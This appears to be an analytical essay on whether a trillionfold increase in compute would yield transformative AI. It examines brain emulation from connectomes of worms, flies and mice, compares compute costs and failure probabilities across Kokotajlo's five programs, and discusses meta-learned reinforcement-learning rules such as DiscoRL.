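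Extra compute helps accurate simulation least in this part of engineering, because the compute required grows with the seventh power of the system's size. Learned models such as AlphaFold may avoid that scaling, but they need data about molecules similar to the ones they are asked to design, and there is no archive of working nanomachines to train them on. Progress would probably come from many rounds of designing, making and testing, with laboratory work limiting the speed.

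Weapons are a faster route to upheaval, and the one Kokotajlo stated with the most confidence. He thought Skunkworks could certainly make it much easier for small countries and private groups to build weapons of mass destruction. A weapon needs to work only once, and its makers may not care about certification, durability or price, so many of the delays that slow useful products would not slow weapons. The makers would still need materials, equipment and some testing, though better simulation would reduce those needs more for some weapons than for others.

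## A roughly copied brain, tuned until it works

Kokotajlo's fifth program, Neuromorph, simulates the human brain. Simulated engineering works best when people know the equations that govern a system and can say what they want from it, but they know only some of the brain's equations. Developers build a rough copy of a brain from a scan, fill the gaps with guesses, and run it for a simulated year to see whether it learns anything interesting. If it doesn't, they change some of the guesses and try again, up to about ten billion times. Kokotajlo considers Neuromorph the least likely of the five programs to succeed, but he gives it more than a 50% chance.

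### What counts as a copy

An emulation of a particular person would have that person's memories and character. It requires a record of the connections in that person's brain, and the methods that can map them in full involve cutting the brain into very thin slices, so nobody could emulate a living person this way. An emulation of a generic brain would behave like a typical member of the species, so researchers could combine measurements from many individuals. Neuromorph requires even less, because the simulated brain only has to learn and do useful things, whether or not it does them the way a human brain would.

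The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the real memory or report that there is none.

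Neuromorph differs from both because it doesn't have to match the behavior of any particular brain. Kokotajlo wrote that he would be extremely surprised if a successful version were recognizable as the person whose brain was scanned, and mildly surprised if it seemed human at all. He imagined something that works roughly as well as an ordinary artificial neural network of the same size. This lower standard makes the task much easier, but it also removes the usual reason for confidence in brain emulation, which is that a sufficiently accurate copy of a working brain has to work.

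### The Hodgkin-Huxley neuron

Kokotajlo's cost estimate uses a model that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, after experiments on a very thick nerve fiber in squid. A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Electrically charged atoms can cross the membrane only through channels, which open and close depending on the voltage. The model calculates how the voltage V changes:

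C × dV/dt = I − g_Na·m³h·(V − E_Na) − g_K·n⁴·(V − E_K) − g_L·(V − E_L)

I is the current coming in from other cells or an electrode, and C is the amount of charge it takes to change the voltage. The other three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each current equals the largest possible conductance (g), times the fraction of channels that are open, times the distance between V and the voltage at which that current would stop (E). The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and determine how many channels are open. Each has its own equation, of the form

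dm/dt = α(V)·(1 − m) − β(V)·m,

where α and β are the rates at which the gates open and close at a given voltage.

Together these equations produce a spike, the brief electrical pulse that most neurons use to signal. A large enough input raises the voltage, which makes m rise quickly. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more sodium channels. About a millisecond later, the sodium channels have shut because h has fallen, and potassium is flowing out because n has risen, so the voltage drops back.

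A computer solves the equations in small steps of time. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds and about 120 FLOP per step, one neuron takes 1.2×10^6 FLOP per second. The cost of the whole program follows from this:

- 1.2×10^6 FLOP per second × 8.6×10^10 neurons ≈ 10^17 FLOP per second for a human brain.
- 10^17 × 3.2×10^7 seconds ≈ 3×10^24 FLOP for a simulated year.
- 3×10^24 × 10^10 runs ≈ 3×10^34 FLOP for the whole search, about a third of the budget.

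One simulated year therefore takes about ten times GPT-3's training compute and less than GPT-4's. Large AI companies could already afford that, and almost all of the trillionfold increase goes into repeating the attempt. A one-year-old can't do useful work, but raising a promising candidate to the age of 30 would take only another 10^26 FLOP.

These equations describe how a neuron fires, but not how the connections between neurons change when an animal learns. Neuromorph relies on learning to turn a badly assembled brain into a useful one, so the developers would have to model those changes themselves.

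### How the cost depends on detail

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2008) estimates the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at several levels of detail. Kokotajlo's figure for a single neuron comes from this paper. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how much would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21.

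| What the computer tracks | FLOP per second | FLOP per simulated year | One-year runs within 10^35 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever is needed for equal ability (Carlsmith) | 10^15 | 3×10^22 | 3×10^12 |
| One Hodgkin-Huxley unit per neuron (Kokotajlo) | 10^17 | 3×10^24 | 3×10^10 |
| A network of spiking neurons (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^18 | 3×10^25 | 3×10^9 |
| Electrical activity in each part of every neuron (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^22 | 3×10^29 | 300,000 |
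| Also the concentrations of small molecules (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^25 | 3×10^32 | 300 |
| Also the states of protein complexes (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^27 | 3×10^34 | 3 |
| Every molecule (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^43 | 3×10^50 | None |

Most participants in the workshop behind the roadmap expected an emulation to need a level of detail between spiking neurons and small molecules. That range allows from three billion runs at the spiking-neuron level down to 300 at the small-molecule level. Carlsmith's figure is lower because he didn't require the machine to work like a brain, so it applies better to someone who already knows how to write the software than to someone copying a scan.

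Synapses are another source of uncertainty. The human neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 1.6×10^14 of them. If the computer updates each one 10,000 times a second at ten FLOP per update, they take about 1.6×10^19 FLOP per second, more than a hundred times as much as the neurons. Updating a synapse just when a spike arrives avoids most of this computation, because neurons usually fire only a few times a second.

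Memory limits large simulations more than arithmetic does. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. A whole mouse brain would then take about 10^14 FLOP per second and 1 to 2 terabytes. A single leading AI chip can do the arithmetic but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. With the same memory per neuron, a human brain would fill 4,500 to 9,000 such chips, which would also have to exchange spikes fast enough to keep up with one another. The Compute Fairy removes this problem by multiplying memory and bandwidth too.

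### The missing worm

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, replied to Kokotajlo that anyone who expects Neuromorph to succeed has to explain why nobody has done the same with a worm. *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimeter long, has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Running 10,000 versions of its nervous system for a simulated day each would take

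302 × 1.2×10^6 × 86,400 × 10,000 ≈ 3×10^17 FLOP,

or about $3 at the price Cotra gave for AlphaStar's training. Yet there is no convincing artificial worm.

The three-dollar search is much shorter than Kokotajlo's. Simulating ten billion worms, each for the usual two-week life, would take about 4×10^24 FLOP, or some $40 million, which is more than a typical biology laboratory could spend. But somebody could have tried many versions of the three-dollar search, and a modest grant would pay for one a thousand times larger. Lack of compute therefore can't explain why there is no artificial worm.

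Kokotajlo's main reply was that Neuromorph isn't an attempt to upload anyone. He fairly distinguished worm researchers, who usually want a model that matches a real worm, from his developers, who would accept anything that learns. In 2013, Eduardo Izquierdo and Randall Beer did something much closer to his proposal. They took a small circuit from the worm's map, one used for steering toward salt, and let an evolutionary search choose the unknown electrical properties. The search found many different settings that let the simulated worm steer successfully. Someone emulating the worm couldn't tell which of these settings are the real worm's, but Kokotajlo needs only one that works.

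A human brain might also tolerate errors better than a worm's. Many of the worm's neurons have a distinct role, so a wrong guess about one can disrupt a behavior. The human cortex repeats similar circuits many times and acquires most of its abilities through experience, and people often recover skills after losing brain tissue. But these recoveries happen in brains that already worked, so they don't show that a brain assembled from guesses would start working. Steering toward salt is also far simpler than what a transformative AI would have to do.

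Larger worm models have made slow progress. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a simulated body and nervous system that can crawl. In its published form, signals pass from the neurons to the muscles, but the body sends nothing back. BAAIWorm, introduced by Zhao and colleagues in 2024, added feedback from the body to the neurons. It has 136 detailed neurons in a body with 96 muscles, and an optimization procedure adjusted its synapses until their activity resembled recordings from real worms. The simulated worm then moved toward a chemical in a realistic zigzag. The model reproduces only this behavior and includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons. A real worm also looks for mates, sleeps, and learns to avoid smells associated with harm.

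The worm's map leaves out a lot. Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons one at a time with light, watched the others respond, and measured how signals traveled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the paths predicted from the map, because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they aren't connected to. The worm has over 300 of these chemicals, called neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes them. Most of the worm's neurons probably don't produce spikes, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few.

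Shah also complained about how much of the design Kokotajlo had left unspecified. A team trying to build Neuromorph would have to choose:

- the rule by which synapses strengthen and weaken
- the kinds of neurons, and the channels in each kind
- the effects of dopamine, hormones and other chemicals that act on large parts of the brain
- the senses, body and surroundings through which the brain gets its experience
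- the score that decides which failed brain was the most promising.

Selection can settle only a limited number of the choices that Kokotajlo leaves to the search. As with Amp, each generation reveals little more than which candidate won. Across 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains each, that adds up to about 200 kilobytes, whereas the human genome holds roughly 750 megabytes. Selection could tune a few thousand general settings, such as the strength of each type of synapse, but the connections would have to come from the scan, good guesses or learning. Early generations would also be hard to score, because a nearly correct brain may produce the same useless noise as a completely wrong one.

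The moral objection to breeding simulated animals applies here too, because most of the ten billion brains would in effect be damaged infants that the developers create and switch off.

### The shortage of recordings

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the work by Zanichelli and colleagues, identifies a lack of experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better brain models. Modelers need a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections, and recordings of the same neurons' activity. Without recordings, they can't determine how strongly a synapse acts or check whether the finished model behaves correctly.

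Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while distinguishing individual cells. Researchers have come closest in larval zebrafish, which are only a few millimeters long, recording about 80% of the brain. In *C. elegans*, they have recorded about half the neurons. These recordings usually last only minutes or hours. Most track the calcium that enters active neurons, typically at 1 to 30 images per second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes. In mice, the largest recordings cover about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, at two images per second.

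The need for data grows quickly as predictions extend further ahead. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the worms' neurons would do next, and the predictions held up for about 20 time steps, or 14 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, based on how quickly errors fell with more data, that predicting 180 steps, about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

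Mapping has advanced faster than recording. The cost per mapped neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to around $100 in recent zebrafish projects, mostly because software took over much of the tracing. Researchers can also image a dead brain for as long as they need, whereas light scatters in living tissue and limits cell-by-cell imaging to the top 1 to 1.5 millimeters of a mouse's brain. They will therefore probably have complete maps of large brains long before they have complete recordings, and will have to infer what each neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably. A trillion times more compute would help train software to make these inferences, but only if experimenters first measured both the structure and the activity of enough neurons.

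### What a complete map made possible in flies

The fruit fly offers the best test of how well a brain model can work when built from a map alone. In 2024, the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Correcting the mapping software's errors took about 33 person-years.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model almost directly. They gave every neuron the same simple equations and used the number of synapses between two neurons as the strength of their connection. They used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excited or inhibited the neurons it connects to. The only number they had to fit was the effect of a single synapse, which they set using what biologists already knew about how flies respond to sugar. The model then predicted which neurons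 take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae, and 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments on real flies.

This is a striking result for such a crude model, whose neurons are silent unless stimulated and whose connections don't change. Most of the predictions concern two well-studied circuits, but the result suggests that wiring carries much of the information that matters, and that rough guesses about the neurons may be good enough for simple reflexes.

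Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) copied the wiring of part of the fly's visual system into a network of about 45,000 simulated neurons. They kept the wiring fixed and used gradient descent to adjust the unknown properties of each cell type until the network could detect motion in videos. Many of the simulated neurons came to respond like their real counterparts, including cells that react only to movement in one direction. Performance depended heavily on having the right connections and on knowing which ones excite and which inhibit.

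Both fly results support emulation more than they support Neuromorph. They worked because the researchers had the true wiring, which Kokotajlo's developers would lack. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the whole, and people have fully corrected only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. In 2020 even the fly's map was incomplete. The "gaps" in a human scan would therefore include nearly every connection. Lappalainen's method would work better for the developers than blind selection, because it uses gradient descent. But with invented wiring, the result would be an artificial neural network whose neurons take an unusual amount of compute to run, and developers might do better to train a normal one.

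Researchers have also begun to join fly brains to bodies. Earlier simulated flies could walk and fly, but ordinary neural networks controlled them. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) reports that a model based on the brain's connectome controlled the movement of a whole fly body. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) uses BANC, a map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord), and reports that the model moved in response to sensory input without any training. The paper appeared only in October 2026, but if other groups confirm the result, it will strengthen the case that wiring alone can produce useful behavior.

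None of this amounts to a complete artificial fly. Real flies court, fight, learn from rejection and keep individual habits for days. Public descriptions seem to have sometimes overstated the science. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) cites a 2026 article in The Verge headlined "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer".

### Large simulations of mammal brains

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. A project called MICrONS produced the most detailed map of any part of its brain, covering a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the total. The researchers first recorded about 75,000 neurons there while the mouse watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. The tissue contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but by January 2025 people had corrected the tracings of only about 1,700 of the long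 output fibers. Most models of mammal brains have been built with less data than this.

| Model | What it contains | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain Project | 4.2 million detailed neurons of rat cortex, with 14.2 billion synapses inferred from cell shapes | Spontaneous activity, and the timing of responses to whisker movements |
| Billeh and colleagues, 2020 | 52,000 detailed and 179,000 simple neurons of mouse visual cortex | Average firing rates, and neurons' preferences for lines of a certain angle or direction of movement |
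| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | An artificial neural network trained on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice | Responses of real neurons to videos that the network had not seen |
| Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2024 | Up to 86 billion simple neurons, connected according to human MRI scans | Slow blood-flow signals of a resting human brain, and responses in a visual task |

The Blue Brain Project, which began in Switzerland in 2005, is the closest real counterpart to Neuromorph. Its researchers had no connectome, so they placed realistic cells at the densities found in real tissue, connected those that came close enough, and removed connections until the totals looked right. This is what Kokotajlo means by filling gaps in a plausible way. The model produced realistic-looking activity but didn't learn to do anything. Critics such as the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that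 wiring can be right on average and still be wrong in the ways that matter. A model with many adjustable numbers can also match recordings for the wrong reasons. The visual cortex model by Billeh and colleagues, for example, reproduced firing rates well, but a later study found that it failed to reproduce a different electrical measurement until researchers changed its connections and added feedback from other areas.

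Wang and colleagues trained a network that predicts neural activity without copying any wiring. After training on several mice, it needed little adjustment for a new one. It is a simulation by the definitions above, and its success shows that predicting neural activity accurately doesn't require copying the mechanism.

The human-scale simulation by Lu, Feng and colleagues ran on 14,012 graphics processors. In November 2025, another team simulated an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. These projects confirm that size is no longer the obstacle. But matching blood-flow signals is a weak test, since each measurement averages over a huge number of neurons and very different circuits could produce the same average. *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (2026) similarly objects that most models built from maps of the connections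 between brain regions reproduce patterns of activity during sleep, wakefulness or disease but perform no cognitive task.

The human-scale runs were in effect single trials of Neuromorph with simpler neurons, and none produced anything intelligent. Nobody was trying for that, and a few failures are weak evidence about a search of ten billion trials. Still, no one has shown that even a small mammalian brain region assembled from statistics can learn a task that is easy for an ordinary neural network. Until someone does, Kokotajlo's "more than 50%" seems too high, particularly since he was not at all confident in it. An inexpensive test would be to assemble a fly's brain from the statistics of its connectome instead of the actual wiring, tune it, and see how much of the fly's behavior returns.

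### Whether emulation could come first

In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a research organization in Seattle, said that emulations of the fruit fly and larval zebrafish could be three to eight years away, and a human one probably a few decades. One of the institute's scientists, Anton Arkhipov, worked on the brain emulation report. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) places a model based on a primate's connectome about ten years away, which looks ambitious because nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an estimate by Sandberg and Bostrom of about a 50% chance of human brain emulation by 2064.

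The physical work makes a much earlier date unlikely. Imaging one mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the fastest electron microscopes, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A human brain is about 2,500 times larger, so imaging one in the same time would take more than 100,000 microscopes, and the images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. At $100 per neuron, the map would cost over $8 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects that the price will approach $1 per neuron by 2030, which would lower the total to roughly $100 billion. Researchers would still need to work out what the neurons do. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so more money could speed up the work considerably, but it would not make tissue easier to stain and slice.

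A copy of a fly or zebrafish brain would come much sooner and cost far less, perhaps a few hundred million dollars, but neither would transform an economy. They could matter indirectly if studying them showed how brains learn from so little experience, since AI developers could use that knowledge without copying a human brain.

Even if OpenAI misses its 2028 target for an automated AI researcher by ten years, it would probably still build one before anyone emulates a person. Better AI also makes it cheaper to trace neurons, correct maps and fit models. Fast progress in AI would therefore bring emulation closer, but AI systems would most likely already be transformative by the time they helped build it. Emulation has the best chance of coming first if machine learning stalls for a long time, since microscopes and maps could keep improving even then.

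## The five programs compared

Kokotajlo's five programs have the same budget of 10^35 FLOP, but they need very different things besides compute.

| Program | Corrected cost (FLOP) | Needed besides compute | Smallest working version so far | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-scale game-playing | 3×10^34 for the games | Recordings of good human play, and a definition of success in each game | The XLand agents, which could play unfamiliar games with familiar physics | Whether skill at games carries over to useful work |
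| Amplified language model | 6×10^34 for training, then 5×10^37 for the full search, or 7.5×10^33 with a model small enough for the public text supply | Far more text than exists, and a score for general-purpose programs | Coding agents, and AlphaEvolve on problems that a computer can score | Whether practice on short tasks teaches work that takes months |
| Simulated evolution | 10^41 without shortcuts, or 9×10^34 from a chimpanzee-like start, not counting the world | A virtual world that rewards intelligence, and creatures to put in it | Avida, whose programs evolved logical operations | Whether a designed world keeps producing new challenges |
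| Simulated engineering | 10^30 per search with ordinary simulations, 10^35 with the largest | Measurements of real materials, and factories to build the results | NASA's ST5 antenna | Whether better designs would transform an economy |
| Rough brain copy | 3×10^34 for ten billion simulated years | A wiring map, recordings of activity, and the rule by which synapses change | A worm's steering circuit with evolved settings | Whether a brain assembled from guesses can learn anything |

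Every program except simulated evolution has a version that fits the compute budget without drastic savings. But fitting the budget doesn't show that a program would work, because most of the compute figures only reflect how much Kokotajlo chose to use. The rough brain copy takes 3×10^34 FLOP because he picked ten billion trials, and nobody knows whether success would take a thousand trials or 10^20. The figure for evolution, 10^41 FLOP, is instead an estimate of the computation that did once produce intelligence.

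The working versions are more informative. People already pay for coding agents, which do the kind of work that could speed up research, so the amplified language model looks like the strongest of the five. Simulated engineering is the most likely to work as described, but the least likely to be transformative if it does. The rough brain copy is the weakest, because its small successes used the wiring of real brains, which the developers in Kokotajlo's scenario wouldn't have.

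### Whether the programs would fail together

Kokotajlo originally answered 90%, reasoning that only one program has to succeed. In April 2021, after talking with several people whose answers were below 80%, he went through the ways 10^35 FLOP might not be enough and lowered his answer to 80%.

He began with scaling laws. The performance of GPT models had followed a steady line over about five orders of magnitude of compute, but it might level off, as he thought had arguably happened with LSTMs, an older type of neural network. He gave this a 20% chance of happening within the next six orders of magnitude, and an 80% chance of ruining the amplified language model if it did. Those two numbers multiply to 16%, close to the 15% he used for the chance that both learning-based programs (the language model and the game-player) fail. He thought scaling laws had little to do with the other three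 programs, and gave a 30% chance that all three of those fail too. If the two groups fail independently, the chance that something works is

1 − 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.955.

Replacing 15% with 40% gives 88%, which he lowered to 85%. He then subtracted a little more because transformative abilities might require long-horizon training, which would take more than 10^35 FLOP, and because there might be problems he hadn't thought of.

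Multiplying the two failure probabilities is correct only if the two groups fail independently. If their failures overlap as much as possible, then whenever the less failure-prone group fails, the other fails too. The chance that at least one group succeeds is then 100% minus the smaller failure probability.

| Both learning-based programs fail | The other three all fail | Something works, if failures are independent | Something works, if failures overlap completely |
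|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30% | 95.5% | 85% |
| 40% | 30% | 88% | 70% |
| 15% | 70% | 89.5% | 85% |
| 40% | 70% | 72% | 60% |

The truth is probably between the last two columns. Suppose there is a 25% chance of some common obstacle. With the obstacle, there is an 85% chance that both learning-based programs fail and a 75% chance that the other three all fail. Without it, these chances are 25% and 15%. The overall failure probabilities are still 40% and 30%, as in the second row, but the chance that all five programs fail rises from 12% to 19%, so the chance that at least one works falls from 88% to 81%. A moderate common cause therefore lowers the estimate by about as much as everything Kokotajlo subtracted at the end.

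One such obstacle could be that brains learn from so little experience by some method that the neural networks of 2020 lack. If so, both learning-based programs would fall short. The rough brain copy would too, unless its developers happened to guess the method, because they have to write the learning rule themselves. Simulated evolution might discover the method, but only if developers can close that program's millionfold gap in compute.

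The lack of a good scoring rule would hamper more of the programs. Developers could still train GPT-7, because predicting text needs no separate score. But they couldn't breed useful general-purpose programs around it, reward a game-player for work outside games, tell which simulated creatures are becoming more intelligent, or pick the most promising of ten thousand brains that all produce noise. Only simulated engineering would be mostly unaffected, because engineers know what they want an engine to do.

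The difficulty of long-horizon training, for which Kokotajlo made a separate subtraction, could also set back more than one program. If the only way to train a system to run a year-long project is to grade it on year-long projects, both learning-based programs would be affected. Simulated evolution would be less affected because it selects creatures based on their whole lifetimes.

The 30% for the other three programs doesn't match Kokotajlo's earlier estimates if the programs fail independently. He had called the rough brain copy the least likely of the five to succeed and still gave it more than a 50% chance. Each of the three therefore had less than a 50% chance of failing, and the chance of all three failing independently would be less than 12.5%. So by April he had either become less confident in them or was already allowing for some common causes of failure within the group.

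Kokotajlo later conceded more. He reviewed a report on the dangers of power-seeking AI by Joseph Carlsmith, who also wrote the estimate of the brain's computing power discussed earlier. In their exchange in the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Kokotajlo agreed that the rough brain copy and simulated engineering were less plausible than the other programs and added only a little probability to the total. The second group's chance of success therefore depends mostly on simulated evolution, and a 30% chance of failure is hard to defend for a program that starts a million times over the compute budget. About 70% seems more reasonable, and the last two rows of the table use that figure.

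Carlsmith's own answer was 65%, but he was estimating when AI systems would have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their strategic situation, which isn't quite the same as being transformative. He gave a 35% chance that systems trained with short horizons would be enough at this scale, so nearly half of his 65% came from other possibilities.

The table also shows that the most important disagreement is about the two learning-based programs. If the chance that both fail is only 15%, the chance that at least one of the five programs succeeds is at least 85%, no matter how unlikely the other three are to work or how strongly the failures are correlated. A strong case for the amplified language model would raise the overall estimate more than adding several weak programs to the list.

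### Inputs without outcomes

Estimating the probability that a program would be transformative requires some idea of what it would produce, but nostalgebraist complained that the sketches describe inputs without outcomes. He thought little would be lost by replacing all five with a single sentence saying that people could greatly scale up language models, game-playing, artificial life, engineering simulations and brain simulations. He also noted that, by Kokotajlo's figures, the evolutionary search in the amplified language model takes as much compute as training GPT-7, so the sketch should explain what the search adds to GPT-7 alone.

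Kokotajlo replied in January 2023 that he had hoped readers would explain why a particular design would fail. He most wanted to see an essay showing that none of the five would work, because he would learn something from it. This was a sensible way to start a discussion, but it is hard to show that a system will fail when nobody has said what it is supposed to achieve.

In the exchange with Carlsmith, Kokotajlo briefly set out the argument he had omitted. It begins by extending the measured trends for existing systems in a straight line to the size of OmegaStar or GPT-7. Scaling had also produced abilities that were not on the original graphs, such as learning a new task from a few examples or applying skills from one task to another. He expected these abilities to grow stronger and new ones to appear, so the larger systems should be able to do more than the extended trends alone would predict.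 He admitted that he had never worked this argument out to his own satisfaction and might be overrating it.

If somebody in 1990 could have listed equally exciting uses for a trillion times more compute, the five programs would be poor evidence that the necessary ideas existed by 2020. Kokotajlo thought the language-model case passes this test. Experts in 2010 who read a description of Amp(GPT-7) would have doubted that it could write grammatical English, because they knew nothing about how language models improve with size. He conceded that the rough brain copy and simulated engineering do badly, because people could have proposed either one decades earlier with about as much evidence.

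The programs differ greatly in how well anyone can relate their inputs to their outcomes. For language models, researchers have measured how loss, benchmark scores and the length of tasks the models can complete change with newer and larger systems. For engineering simulations, they have a few curves, such as the one for weather forecasts, which show steady but modest returns. For game-playing agents, they can use compute to predict how often one agent beats another, but not what the winner can do. Nobody has a comparable curve for simulated evolution or for brains assembled from statistics, so nostalgebraist's objection applies fully to those two programs.

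For language models, Kokotajlo and Carlsmith narrowed the disagreement further. Both expected the scaling trends to continue for at least a few more orders of magnitude. They were unsure what that would mean in practice, since a system can predict text as well as a person and excel at multiple-choice tests without being able to plan and carry out a long project. Later measurements of time horizons have settled part of this question, but not for projects that take months.

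### Learned learning algorithms as a sixth program

The AI researcher David Krueger, who had read Kokotajlo's question but not his answers, commented that people imagining so much compute should think beyond bigger neural networks. He thought it would probably be more productive to search for new learning algorithms, which might start a process of self-improvement even if today's neural networks turn out to be a dead end. One term he used for this was AI-generating algorithms, or AI-GAs.

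Jeff Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, had argued that researchers should try to automate the whole design of an intelligent system instead of inventing its parts one by one. His proposal has three components:

- An algorithm searches for network architectures.
- An algorithm learns the rule by which the networks learn.
- An algorithm generates the environments in which they practice.

Clune's main evidence is the history of machine learning. Computer vision researchers spent years hand-designing edge and texture detectors, but from about 2012 networks that learned everything from data did better. Clune expects the same to happen to learning algorithms. He was unsure whether his approach would beat ordinary research, mostly because it needs so much computation, but he wrote that his confidence would increase greatly if vastly more compute magically became available tomorrow. Kokotajlo's scenario,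 written two years later, is almost exactly that.

This program only partly overlaps with simulated evolution. Clune says his proposal is not an evolutionary approach, because an outer search can also use gradients, which provide far more information per trial than selection does.

Clune also disagrees with parts of Kokotajlo's other programs. Self-play in a fixed game can produce a superb player, but playing virtual soccer won't teach an agent to write poetry. Kokotajlo's food-dispensing monoliths reward intelligence directly, but an IQ test can't guide a search that starts with bacteria, because all bacteria score zero. Once scores start to differ, the creatures with the highest scores may not be the ones whose descendants become intelligent. Clune would instead reward the environment generator for producing worlds in which agents make progress, and in which agents from earlier worlds learn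 faster than beginners. He doesn't claim to know that this would work, and he calls the choice of reward a wide open question.

Learned learning rules already existed in primitive form in 2020, so Kokotajlo's question allows them. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule that was trained only on toy problems, and agents that used it then learned to play Atari games at a nontrivial level.

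Five years later, DeepMind built a much larger version. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) replaced the usual hand-written loss, the formula that determines how an agent changes as it learns, with a second neural network called the meta-network. The meta-network starts with random parameters, so the updates it produces are useless at first. It trains many agents, each in its own game. The system measures how well the agents end up playing and calculates how to change the meta-network so that the next agents learn better. After enough rounds, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents in games that were not part of its own training.

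The first rule, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games, and the second, Disco103, from a wider range of environments. According to DeepMind, the rules beat or rivaled the best human-designed ones on several benchmarks, including games unlike those used for discovery, and also worked for agents much larger than the ones that produced them. Performance rose with the number, variety and difficulty of the training games. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) accepts this assessment for single agents and uses the released Disco103 rule in tasks where several agents must cooperate.

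This is encouraging because it is a small working version of the sixth program and improves with scale. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), the best version of Disco57 took about 34.2 billion steps of play, less than half of what a single AlphaStar agent experienced. The discovery process needs much more computation per step than ordinary training because it has to trace the meta-network's effect through many successive updates. Researchers often approximate or ignore part of that calculation to save compute, and with a trillion times more they wouldn't have to. 10^35 FLOP would be enough for about five billion training runs as large as GPT-4's, each with a different learning rule.

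Five billion is again an input. DiscoRL's rules make agents better at learning games with clear rewards, which is far short of a rule that lets a machine learn a profession as quickly as a person does. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that the field also lacked good comparisons between its methods. Clune thought an AI-generating algorithm might do little of interest until somebody combined the right ingredients with enough compute, and then improve suddenly. If so, we could learn little about large versions from small ones.

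Adding this program to the list raises the chance that at least one program works, but by less than its novelty suggests. It could find a learning principle that people have missed, so it guards against one of the shared causes of failure. But it still needs good scores, because the meta-network improves only in the direction that the agents' rewards define.

### Systems that combine the programs

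Kokotajlo treated the programs as separate approaches, but his own sketches mix them. OmegaStar reads the internet, GPT-7's programs evolve, and OmegaStar may take over the design work in simulated engineering. Real developers have mixed the approaches further, usually by building around a language model. SIMA 2 combines a language model with game-playing, and today's reasoning models combine text prediction with reinforcement learning. AlphaEvolve combines a language model with evolutionary search, and people have used it on engineering problems such as power grids and quantum circuits.

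AlphaEvolve has also produced learning algorithms. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind had it rewrite algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. One of the resulting algorithms, a new variant of a standard method that reduces a player's regret about past choices, outperformed the best existing versions. This project draws on the language-model, evolutionary and learned-algorithm programs. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) also uses language models to evolve reinforcement-learning algorithms. Researchers can read and check an algorithm that a language model writes as code, unlike DiscoRL's meta-network.

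A language model can also spend such a search adjusting details. *DiscoGen* (2026) has models improve a learning algorithm on two Atari-style games, then tests the result on hidden games. An automated system refined the instructions, and the main advice in one version is to use a somewhat larger network and a moderate amount of random exploration. That version also includes a warning that improving on one game at the expense of another hurts results on the hidden games. The advice is useful, but any engineer would try it, and none of it is a new principle of learning.

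*GREMLIN* combines two of Clune's components without a language model, by training a DiscoRL-style rule on software-generated games. It used 224.8 million steps, less than 1% of Disco57's total, so its results can't show how the combination would perform at scale.

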